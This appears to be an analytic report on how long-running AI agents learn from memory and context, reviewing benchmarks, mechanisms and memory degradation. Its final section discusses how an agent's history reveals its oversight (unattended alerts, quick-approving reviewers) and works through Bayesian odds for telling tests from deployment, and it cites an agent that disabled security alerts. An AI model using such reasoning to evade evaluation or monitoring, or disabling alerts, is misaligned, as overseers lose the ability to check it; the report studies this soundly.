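The models seem mostly to have imitated the earlier attempts in their context. When Qwen-3.5-9B saw ten earlier programs for a problem, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16% to 34%. Marking every earlier program as a failure, or instructing the model to try something different, left the share at 27% or more. A raw log of failed fixes could therefore make the coding agent more likely to repeat them. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with written reflections on them, the share fell to about 12%, which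 was lower than with no record.

Frontier agents with richer feedback can do more than imitate. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 difficult tasks. It worked continuously in one condition and made six separate two-hour attempts in the other, starting from scratch each time, with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so repeated attempts alone do not explain the gain. However, the continuous agent kept its files as well as its context, so the 6.9-point difference reflects the effect of both.

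In one of the test runs, for example, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves and submitted 224 versions in twelve hours. Only 27 noticeably improved on its best score so far, but that score still rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The feedback scored parts of the analysis separately, so the agent could find the weakest part and concentrate on it.

Across all 134 *EdgeBench* tasks, average performance S after t hours closely followed the curve

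S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how sharply the curve rises. Progress is fast at first and then slows, so the last few hours add much less than the first few. Newer models move along the curve faster. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the gain in the first two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

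The results of Kwon and colleagues and *EdgeBench* are compatible, because a single number gives little information about what went wrong and Kwon and colleagues tested models much weaker than Opus 4.8. They did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, so a frontier agent may not ignore scores to the same extent. But their experiments show that an agent can improve as its record grows without learning which of its actions worked.

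### What happens inside the model

All the leading explanations involve attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens as it processes the current one. The model computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the model adds to its calculation. Each layer has many attention heads doing this in parallel.

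**Copying patterns.** In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the context and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the token that came before it. The induction head can then find the token marked with A, which is B, and copy it.

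Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using their context. Changing the architecture to make the heads easier to form shifted the timing of both events together. Disabling the heads in small models greatly weakened in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Literal copying also cannot solve the refunds problem, because 47 appears nowhere in the log. Some of the heads they studied matched similar items as well as identical ones, which might be a step toward more abstract learning, but such matching is still far simpler than counting letters.

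**Implicit gradient descent.** Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. A model might do something equivalent with temporary values while it reads. Take examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a simple predictor w · x that starts with w = 0. For the squared error ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², one step of size η gives

w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is then

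w · x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention head, without the usual rescaling of its match scores, computes Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q). If the values v are the example answers, the keys k the example inputs and the query q the new input, the two expressions are the same apart from the constant η. One pass of attention can therefore give the same answer as a step of training.

Von Oswald and colleagues set out this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They also trained small models only on regression problems and found that the models' predictions closely matched those of the construction. This shows what attention can do, but it is much less clear whether language models trained on ordinary text do the same. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) compared in-context learning in pretrained language models with actual gradient descent on the same examples and found that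 the two behaved differently. For instance, the order of the examples affected them to different degrees.

**Bayesian inference over tasks.** On this account, a model learns many possible tasks in training, and the context tells it which one it is facing. Xie and colleagues (2022) express the prediction as an average over tasks, weighted by how probable the context makes each one:

p(answer | context) = Σ p(answer | task, context) × p(task | context)

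In the machine example, suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the number depends on the length of the name and a 99% probability that the company chose machines at random. Each line of the log is certain under the length rule but has a probability of 1/10 under random choice. After one line, the probability of the length rule is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. It reaches 50% after two lines and 91% after three. A few examples can thus change the model's behaviour suddenly without changing its weights.

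Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text generated from a mixture of hidden topics. The models learned in context, but not when all the text came from one topic. Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in classification examples with random ones barely reduced the accuracy of real language models, which would make sense if the examples mainly identify the task. Kwon and colleagues interpret their own results on scores as the same effect.

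But Wei and colleagues (2023) found that the largest models they tested followed reversed labels, while small ones stuck to what they had learned in training. Together with the label-swapping result of Agarwal and colleagues, this suggests that larger models given more examples can learn a new relationship, not just recognise an old one.

These explanations could all be partly right, because describing which answer a model should reach is compatible with describing how its attention heads reach it. The strongest evidence for each comes from small models or artificial tasks. Testers cannot yet use any of them to predict what a frontier agent will learn from three months of notes.

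### How much a context can hold

The largest commercial models now have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* both list one million, and anyone can download the weights of Tencent's model.

Suppose the coding agent has worked for 90 sessions of 200,000 tokens each:

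90 × 200,000 = 18,000,000 tokens

1,000,000 / 18,000,000 ≈ 5.6%

A million-token window could hold five whole sessions and nothing from the other 85. In practice it would hold less, because the current task, the instructions and the model's own output also take up space.

Models also don't use everything in the window equally well. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents. Position still mattered in later experiments by Kwon and colleagues, although models had improved a great deal by then. Moving the most successful earlier program to the end of the record raised the rate at which Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced it from 3% to 13%, a far larger effect than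 changing its score.

Dou and colleagues found that solve rates fell as inputs grew longer, at both high and low reasoning effort. Longer inputs may also come with harder tasks, so length might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. That is more than a million-token window can hold, so the harness must be removing or condensing material.

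Long contexts take a lot of compute because standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Some models limit this by attending to only some of the earlier tokens. In Hy4 Preview, a low-compute scoring step selects 2,048 of them for each new token. In a full window that is about 0.2% of the text, so even a model with its whole history in context would attend to only a small part of it at each step.

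Providers reduce the cost further by caching, or saving the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. At those rates, an agent that takes 500 steps with 900,000 tokens in its context would pay about $3,600 for input without caching, and about $90 if all of that input came from the cache. OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which gives developers a reason to keep contexts well below the maximum.

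### What compaction loses

Fitting summaries of all 90 sessions into a million-token window would leave about 11,000 tokens for each session, so each summary would have to be 18 times shorter than its original.

How compaction affects learning depends on what the summary keeps. Suppose the harness compacts the session with the machine log, and the summary reads "ran the refunds tests on machine 47; all passed". This accurately describes the finished task, but the next request is for the invoices service. The three examples are gone, and many rules would fit the one remaining case, so the model may have to guess again. The summary "machine number = 40 + letters in the service's name" would have taken up about as much space and kept everything the agent needed.

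In *EdgeBench*, the Seed team ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. In both conditions, the agent had the same kind of workspace and could keep notes and files. The agent with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. Notes and summaries evidently did not replace everything the longer context held, although the narrowing gap might mean that they made up for some of it.

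Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models to manage their own contexts. *Context Language Models* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for the number of edits it makes or the amount of text it removes may lead to needless edits that discard important information. Edits can also make cached results unusable, which removes part of the saving. The paper's solution is to reward efficiency only in runs where the agent completed the task. This protects information the current task requires, but not facts that only a later task will need, because losing them doesn't affect whether the current task succeeds.

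### What lasts over three months

During a months-long deployment, anything the model picks up from its context but doesn't write down lasts only until that text leaves the window. This includes patterns it has inferred from examples but never stated, such as how much detail a particular developer likes in a code review. It also includes the tendency to imitate its own recent work. If the coding agent has spent the afternoon writing very cautious patches, having them in its context makes another cautious patch more likely, but the next morning's session starts without that influence.

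Whatever the model or the harness puts into a note, skill or summary survives if a later session retrieves it. Explicit facts and rules survive most easily because they are short. The agent's work also survives in the repository, and a model that reads its own earlier code there can pick up the same style again. A fresh copy working in the same repository would see the same examples, so this kind of learning contributes little to the experience gap.

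If a note survives, the model still has to apply it through in-context learning each time the harness retrieves it. The models in *CL-bench* often failed to apply the right rule even when it was in their context, and an agent can fail to apply a rule from its own notes in the same way. Two agents with identical memory stores but different models may therefore differ from their freshly tested copies by very different amounts.

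Writing a lesson down can also preserve a mistake. Three lines of a log might fit the length rule by coincidence. While those lines remain in the context, the model can compare them with new cases and reconsider the rule. But if the note contains only the rule, the model can't tell from it in later sessions how little evidence supported the rule.

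## How much does accumulated experience change what an agent can do?

Three months of notes could leave the coding agent better or worse than a fresh copy. Few published studies measure this difference directly by running the same tasks from both the accumulated state and an empty one. Many instead report a score that rises as an agent works through a series of tasks, which can happen even if the agent has learned nothing.

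### What can look like learning

Suppose a fresh copy fixes 40% of hard bugs and 80% of easy ones, and the coding agent happens to get hard bugs in its first month and easy ones in its third. Its success rate would double even if its notes didn't help.

Task order can also make an agent appear to forget. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the running average score of agents with eight memory setups. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average for a small model, Qwen3-8B, fell 9 to 17 percentage points from its peak under all eight. Dong and colleagues treat this as degradation. But some setups only retrieved recent examples while others wrote general lessons, so a shared cause, such as harder problems near the end of the set, seems at least as likely. If so, a fresh copy working through the same problems in the same order would show the same drop,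 and subtracting its scores from the agent's would remove it.

If a test repeats a bug report, an agent that saved the fix can pass without having learned anything that helps with other bugs. The saved fix is useful in a company where the same problems recur, but the gain is narrower than one might infer from the score.

Extra attempts can also raise a score. An agent that passes a task half the time has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two independent tries. Dong and colleagues tested two versions of one memory method, ExpeL, in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. Qwen3-8B scored 6.4 points higher than without memory when it had one try per task, and 26.4 points higher when it had several. About three-quarters of the larger gain came with the extra tries. Some of that may still be due to learning, because more tries also give the agent more experience to store.

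### The Continual Learning Exam

Retries matter for interpreting the results of *Continual Learning Exam*, which appeared in October 2026. The benchmark has 120 tasks with five linked levels each. To unlock the next level, an agent must meet every item on the current level's checklist, which has 27 items on average. If it fails, the remaining levels of that task count as failed too.

The developers ran 17 combinations of model and harness through the whole benchmark twice. In the first run, agents had one submission per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In the second, an agent that failed learned which broad category of the checklist it had missed and could submit once more. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, scored best in both runs, completing 42.17% of levels in the first and 47.67% in the second, a difference of 33 levels.

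Agents kept their accumulated state from task to task in both runs, so this 5.5-point rise does not measure the difference between an experienced agent and a fresh copy. The second run added feedback and a retry, and it cost $721 instead of $411. The benchmark's developers say that a matched run with a reset harness would isolate the contribution of retained knowledge, but they have not reported one.

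Comparing earlier levels with later ones doesn't solve the problem. In the first run, Opus 5 passed the first level of 95 tasks, the second of 59, the third of 45, the fourth of 30 and the fifth of 24. These counts have to fall because one failure ends a task. It passed 62% of the remaining tasks at the second level, 76% at the third, 67% at the fourth and 80% at the fifth. These rates look a little like improvement, but the tasks that reached the later levels are probably the ones that suited the model best.

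The benchmark gives clear evidence that the harness matters. With feedback and a retry, the same six models completed an average of 28.2% of levels in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. This 11.4-point gap is about twice the median gain from feedback and a retry, which was 5.3 points across all 17 combinations. The two harnesses handle memory differently, but they also differ in other ways, so memory may account for only part of the gap.

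### Local facts and rules

The best evidence that experience helps an agent comes from cases where the agent lacks a specific fact or rule. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) tested this with 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In every condition, the agent could search about 700 policy documents, so the test measured what memory added to ordinary document search. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four consecutive rounds.

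The experiment compared two levels of feedback. In one condition, the agent found out after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

| Model | No memory | Verdicts only | Verdicts and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The gains from corrections are large compared with the uncertainty from having only 97 tasks. The 95% interval for the gain is 5.7 to 15.7 points for Mistral Large and 8.8 to 21.1 points for Sonnet 5.

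The timing also suggests that the stored lessons caused the improvement. In the first round, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections, while its score without memory stayed flat. Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48 with corrections.

Corrections were much more useful than verdicts for tasks the agent never solved without memory. For Mistral Large, these were 84 of the 97 tasks. It solved 22 of them at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts. With only a verdict, the agent still had to find the right action by itself.

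A strict measure of reliability would have missed these gains. The benchmark's usual metric, passᵏ, is the chance that k trials drawn at random from those recorded all succeed. For n trials with c successes,

passᵏ = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Take a task that the agent fails once and then passes three times. It contributes 0.75 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2, 0.25 at k = 3 and 0 at k = 4. At k = 4, an agent that learned from its first failure looks the same as one that never solved the task. Mistral Large scored 3.1% on this measure in all three conditions.

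The simulated customer spoke differently each time, so the agent had to recognise the situation before it could apply a lesson, rather than just look up a saved answer. Lessons saved by one model also worked for the other. When Mistral Large read the store that Sonnet 5 had built, it succeeded in 28.9% of trials, far more than with its own store. Sonnet 5 had solved many more of the tasks, so its store contained more working rules. Sonnet 5's success rate also rose, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it read Mistral Large's store.

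However, lessons from one task helped little with the others. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round scores were close to those without memory, probably because each banking task depends on its own rule. The setup also favoured memory, since the feedback was always correct and every task was repeated. Each condition ran only once, and the company that makes the memory system carried out the study.

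Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence from tasks that did not simply repeat. In October 2026 they compared their Hippocam system with six others and with a model that had no added memory, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In StreamBench, the agents had to diagnose 150 patients from a list of possible diseases and choose the right software tool for 150 requests, and they saw the correct answer after each attempt. In ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, they worked through practice tasks before the scored ones.

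| System | What it keeps | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | StreamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Nothing | 78.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| HiAgent | Summaries of completed subgoals | 85.1 | 56.7 | 69.0 |
| Mem0 | Short facts | 87.3 | 58.6 | 69.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons about reasoning | 85.1 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Letta | Layered memory, as in MemGPT | 85.1 | 71.2 | 81.3 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 95.5 | 87.2 | 79.0 |
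| ACE | A playbook of strategies | 97.8 | 91.9 | 75.0 |
| Hippocam | A tree of messages at several levels of detail | 97.8 | 81.9 | 81.7 |

Four of the seven systems scored 6 to 13 points higher than the plain model on StreamBench, and the other three scored almost the same as it did. The patients and requests were new, but the diseases and tools stayed the same, so an agent could improve by remembering facts about them. Hippocam's lead over Letta is only 0.4 points, and Zeng and colleagues had to adapt some of the rival systems to the benchmarks. The broader result, that several different designs help, does not depend on which one scored highest.

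### Procedures

Household chores depend less on private facts than on good procedures, such as knowing where to look for a mug and when to clean it. All seven systems beat the plain model in ALFWorld, by 7 to 19 points. In ScienceWorld, the same model gained 25 points with ACE and lost 10 with HiAgent. Experience can therefore greatly improve an agent's procedures, but the result depends heavily on how the harness stores that experience.

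A simple record of earlier attempts can be enough to improve an agent's performance. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 54% to 90% when all the records of successful episodes were in its context. Four setups that turned the same kind of experience into written lessons scored between 58% and 85%. Zeng and colleagues also found no benefit from turning experience into written strategies. When they replaced part of Hippocam's consolidation with ACE's method for writing a playbook, the agent still completed nearly every ALFWorld task but needed an average of 9.0 actions instead of 8.1.

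Better procedures may make an agent faster without making its work better. Prakash Mel Krishnan compared two customer-support agents with the same model, prompt and tools, only one of which had persistent memory. The first experiment used synthetic tickets, and the second used real-world tickets in three paired sessions. The agent with memory used tools 3.7 to 4.9 times more efficiently per ticket, and its lead grew during each session.

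When a judge compared the two agents' answers side by side, though, the agent without memory won 74.5% to 80.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. Krishnan attributes this to tone. The agent without memory remained apologetic and accommodating, like a new employee who makes up for missing context with extra politeness. Scoring each answer separately did not reveal the difference at all. With so few sessions, the exact ratios could easily change in a larger study, but the design is close to a true matched comparison. The result shows why a tester should measure quality as well as effort.

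Memory can speed up an agent without changing its actions. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a small helper model a record of past tasks and had it guess what would happen next while the main agent waited. Each correct guess saved the main agent some waiting. In ALFWorld, the helper's guesses were right 40.0% of the time, compared with 16.3% without the record.

The largest claimed improvement comes from Anthropic, which reported in May 2026 that completion rates at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold with the dreaming feature of Claude Managed Agents. Harvey's agents remembered details such as workarounds for particular file types and patterns in how tools behave. Harvey ran the test itself, and Anthropic, which sells the product, published the result without the starting rate, the number of tasks or a description of the control. Since a completion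 rate can't exceed 100%, a sixfold rise must have started from about 17% or less. An agent that keeps failing because it can't open a certain type of file could plausibly improve that much from a single note, but the result is weak evidence of how much memory would help an agent that already completes most of its work.

### Skill that carries over to new work

An experienced employee can often handle a new kind of job better than a beginner, but there is much weaker evidence that stored experience helps agents with new kinds of tasks.

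Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, tested memory in teams of agents. Four models each worked through 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. Wu and colleagues designed a memory system, LLMA-Mem, to turn repeated successes into reusable procedures. It raised the overall score by 0.3 to 5.9 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, and lowered it by 0.6 points in the other. Teams using two older memory designs scored lower than teams without memory in 13 of 24 comparisons.

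Even the largest of these gains is hard to interpret as better work. The score is half task quality and half communication between agents. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on research tasks, the overall score rose 5.9 points, but task quality fell slightly, from 75.5 to 75.1, while communication rose from 58.5 to 65.6. The overall score is also an average of running averages, so in a sequence of 100 tasks the first counts about 500 times as much as the last, even though accumulated experience should help most on the later tasks.

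Dong and colleagues tested whether memory helps agents on tasks that never entered it. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B solved 75.0% of these held-out tasks without memory and between 58.3% and 70.8% with four different memory methods. One of these methods, the multiple-try version of ExpeL, had gained 26.4 points on the tasks the agent learned from but scored 62.5% on the held-out ones. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 24 held-out tasks, so the agent may have solved just three fewer with ExpeL than without memory. On engineering exam questions, all eight memory setups did better than no memory, by 1 to 8 points. Results were worse on less closely related kinds of task, where some memories lowered scores.

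Zeng and colleagues ran a more direct test. Their agents first built up memory from household chores in ALFWorld and then did a series of science experiments in ScienceWorld. A second set of agents did the same experiments in the same order but started with an empty memory. Both sets could keep learning during the experiments, so the difference in their results shows how much the household experience helped in a new field.

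Household experience raised the ScienceWorld score from 55.9 to 75.1 with Hippocam and from 52.5 to 66.5 with ACE. HiAgent's score hardly changed, and the other four systems scored lower than when they started empty. Mem0 fell from 50.7 to 22.6. A-Mem had the highest score among systems that started empty, at 73.9, but dropped to 65.9 with its household notes. The pattern was similar but weaker when agents moved from answering research questions to checking factual claims. Only Hippocam and ACE gained, by 6.0 and 2.0 points, and Letta lost 9.9.

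These results show that transfer is possible, and the gain with ACE is especially useful evidence because Zeng and colleagues did not design that system. But the results come from one model and two pairs of fields, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. For most of the systems Zeng and colleagues tested, old experience was useless or harmful in a new field. An agent that has spent three months on a company's payment code may therefore do much better than a fresh copy on that code, but worse than a fresh copy on its first day with the company's marketing data.

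### How rewriting damages a store

Experience can make an agent perform worse even when it stays with the same work. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 19 ARC-AGI-style puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. The model then went through the puzzles with the correct solutions provided, updating its written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 54% of them.

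The experience was accurate, so the fault had to lie in what the model did with it. When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in a single pass, instead of updating them repeatedly from the same material, it still solved every puzzle.

A model will often score lower on a second attempt at puzzles that were chosen because it had solved them, so part of the drop could be chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point loss is smaller than the first result but a more reliable estimate.

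They then changed what the model could do when it updated its lessons, to find out which step caused the damage.

| What the model could do in each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add new lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

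A ban on rewriting recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well raised the recovery to 26.8 points. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but in this comparison most of the recovery came from hiding the old lessons. An early mistake can apparently mislead the model each time it writes another lesson. Even the best of these methods scored lower than keeping the original records, because the model lost useful details when it first summarised those records.

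Some of the faulty lessons grouped together puzzles that needed different solutions. Others left out the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, for example, a lesson about moving objects misled the agent when it also had to clean them. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure made the agent keep clicking through to the next page of results instead of buying the product. Deleting that procedure raised the success rate. Adding filler text up to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the longer context did not cause the problem.

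Stronger models and more freedom didn't prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memory in a coding harness, where they could inspect, revise and delete anything.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

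All four models first improved and then lost 10 to 22 points from their peaks. Sonnet 5 still finished ahead of where it started, so a decline doesn't always cancel the benefit. The strongest model had the least to gain from memory and finished 10 points below its score without it. Newer models may be better at using memory, but this comparison is no reason to assume that greater capability alone will prevent the decline.

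Puzzles are a hard test for written lessons because the agent has to find an abstract pattern and has few plain facts to remember. The coding agent's note about Redis would probably survive many more rewrites than a theory of grid puzzles. How often the agent consolidates its memory may also matter, since a single pass over a large set of original records was safe in these experiments and frequent updates were not. Running Anthropic's dreaming process every night on the previous night's output would be closer to the harmful pattern of frequent updates, even though the older stores still exist.

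Dong and colleagues found similar instability across a wider range of tasks by retesting agents on work they had already done. They define backward transfer over t updates as

BWT(t) = average of [score on a task with the memory from t updates later − score on that task at the time]

At t = 1, the agent has just stored what it learned from the task, including any feedback. Its score on the same task should rise, but it often rose by less than 5 points and sometimes fell. As t grew, the benefit usually fluctuated or shrank, and agents increasingly failed tasks they could solve with an earlier version of their memory. The tasks stay the same, so these losses can't be due to later tasks being harder. The larger gains in *Learning on the Job* may be due in large part to its corrections, which specified exactly what the agent should have done.

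### How stores age

Facts can also become harder to use as a store grows, even if nobody rewrites them. Zhu and colleagues studied this over 50 simulated sessions with ten memory systems. They distinguish four kinds of ageing:

- compression, in which a detail disappears when a model summarises or rewrites it;
- interference, in which similar entries crowd out the right one;
- revision, in which the agent uses a value that has since changed;
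- maintenance, in which an operational change, such as a new model, removes knowledge the agent already had.

Each type of memory had its own weakness. A basic store that kept all the original text and searched it by similarity lost no facts. But between sessions 8 and 50, its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 29 to 37 points, depending on the model, because the search increasingly returned similar entries about something else. Agents using MemoryOS, a store that also kept everything, gave an outdated value for 78% to 87% of the facts that had changed. When a model regularly consolidated the memory to fit a fixed budget, only 4% to 25% of those answers were out of date, but the memory had lost between 30% and 97% of the stored facts by session 50.

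Some agents hardly declined. When Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, it lost 1% of the facts and gave an outdated value for 4% of those that had changed. GPT-4o-mini lost 76% with the same type of memory. An agent can therefore avoid decline over this period, at least for plain facts, if a capable model writes the notes. However, the 50 sessions contained only about 122,000 tokens, and three months of real work could easily produce a hundred times as much.

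Some questions remained difficult even with the complete history in context. An agent may be able to state a setting's current value but not how many times it has changed, because no single entry contains the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a harness should keep running totals of this kind instead of leaving the model to work them out later.

Most of these figures come from direct questions, such as what a certain value is. Real work is harder because a user is more likely to ask for an email to "my gym" without saying that the agent needs to remember which gym. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues turned their questions into requests like this. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. The agent left out the missing detail, inserted a placeholder or used the wrong name, and it asked the user in only a minority of cases. A team could ask its coding agent which database the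 tests need, get the right answer, and still see the agent forget to start Redis.

### Replacing the model

Companies replace models every few months, and a long-running agent's notes often outlast the model that wrote them. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by swapping the model at session 30 and continuing to session 50. A paired run kept the old model, so comparing the two runs isolates the effect of the swap.

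Stores that kept the original text, or facts extracted from it, barely changed, losing at most an additional 3% of their facts. Stores that the model itself rewrote sometimes changed a great deal. In the worst case, a consolidated memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained until the swap lost an additional 64% of its facts. But a set of self-managed notes that GPT-4o-mini had started kept 21% more of its facts when another model took over.

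The outcome depended on how the new model handled this type of memory, and a more capable model could lose more than the one it replaced. Upgrading the coding agent's model could therefore improve its programming while the new model gradually deleted what the old one had learned about the company. Testing the new model with an empty memory store would show the improvement but not the loss.

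## What can a long-running agent know about its situation that a fresh copy cannot?

An agent's stored experience can make it better or worse at its tasks. That experience also includes information about the agent's situation, such as where it runs, who checks its work, and what happened after it acted. This knowledge is called situational awareness. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) uses a demanding definition, under which a model must know facts about itself, draw inferences about its situation, and act on what it knows.

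### What training supplies and what only a history supplies

Every copy of a model gets most of its knowledge about itself from training. It can usually state that it is a language model, which company made it, and roughly what such models can do. Training can even prepare a model for a particular test: Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on a written description of a test, with no examples, and the models could then pass it. But training can't teach a model how well it does in one particular job. The coding agent's notes might record that it has misread the company's database scripts four times. A fresh copy has the same weights, so it probably has the same weakness, but no record of those mistakes. If the company has since switched to another model, the notes describe the previous model's mistakes.

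A fresh copy has general knowledge of repositories and servers, and it can learn a lot more about its surroundings by listing the files, reading the git log and checking the clock. These are facts about the world, x. A long-running agent also knows facts from its history that it can no longer observe, such as where the payment service ran before June, and facts that take months to observe, such as which abandoned-looking folder the finance team opens every quarter.

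Laboratories publish a lot about how they monitor their models, and later models may learn about it in training. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe. But published descriptions don't cover how a particular company oversees its agents. An agent would know only from its history there that a certain reviewer approves small changes within a minute, or that nobody answers alerts on Sundays. A fresh copy could learn this only by acting and seeing what happened, and each attempt might set off an alert.

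Knowing about oversight can also help an agent behave well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. A note explaining the purpose of those notifications might have prevented the mistake, but it would also have shown later sessions where the monitoring was.

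Training can't teach the agent the consequences of its own actions in this job, because they all came later. The coding agent may have a note that a retry limit it raised in week three caused duplicate payments in week five. A fresh copy might find the episode in the company's issue tracker, but it would take the change for someone else's work unless the entry named the agent. Most tests also end long before a consequence like this could appear.

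### How a history bears on whether the agent is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, adds the mirror image, in which a model recognises that it is in real use. Both are judgements about probability. Write D for deployment and T for a test. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the agent has seen some details:

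P(D | details) / P(T | details) = [P(D) / P(T)] × [P(details | D) / P(details | T)]

If the details are independent of one another, the last factor is the product of one ratio for each detail.

Suppose the coding agent starts with even odds and its notes contain ten small details, such as a meeting that someone moved twice and a reviewer's running joke about the office printer. Each is twice as likely to appear in deployment as in a test. The odds become

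1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

in favour of deployment, which is a probability of 99.9%. No single detail is persuasive, but together they nearly settle the question. A fresh copy with none of these notes has to rely on the task and whatever it can see around it.

The result depends on both assumptions. If one program wrote all ten notes, they could be either all genuine or all fake, and together provide no more evidence than a single detail, which would leave the odds of deployment at 2 to 1. If the agent initially thought a test was 99 times as likely as deployment, the same ten independent details would raise the odds of deployment to only about 10 to 1.

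Now suppose an evaluator saves a snapshot of the agent's state and starts a test from it. All ten details are there, and each is exactly as likely in the test as in deployment. Every ratio is 1, and the odds stay even. A fabricated history has the same effect if the model can't tell it from a real one. Evaluators wouldn't have to do this every time. If one test in ten started from a copied history, and the agent knew it, the ten details would multiply the odds by only

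1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024) ≈ 9.9

so the agent would end at about 10 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1.

Genuine notes are evidence that the history happened, but they can't establish that the present session is real, because a tester can load a real memory store into a simulated company. To judge the present session, the agent has to compare its notes with what it finds. If it has recorded that the API tests take ten minutes and the results now arrive after two seconds, something has changed. An authentic history could therefore make a careless simulation easier to recognise.

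OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes tests that start from real conversations with identifying details removed, partly so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When the agent calls a tool in such a test, another model invents the tool's response, using a snapshot of the repository and the recorded tool calls. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal the simulation. Some evidence is very hard to fake. The Alignment Forum essay gives the example of writing a message to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and seeing it appear there.

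An empty memory store may suggest a test. If 90% of tests begin with an empty store but only 10% of deployed sessions do, then finding the store empty multiplies the odds of a test by nine. The strength of the clue depends on how much those two rates differ. Deployed agents can have empty stores too, since every agent has one on its first day and many users never turn memory on. An empty store would be most suspicious if everything else suggested an established job, for example if the prompt thanked the agent for its work last month.

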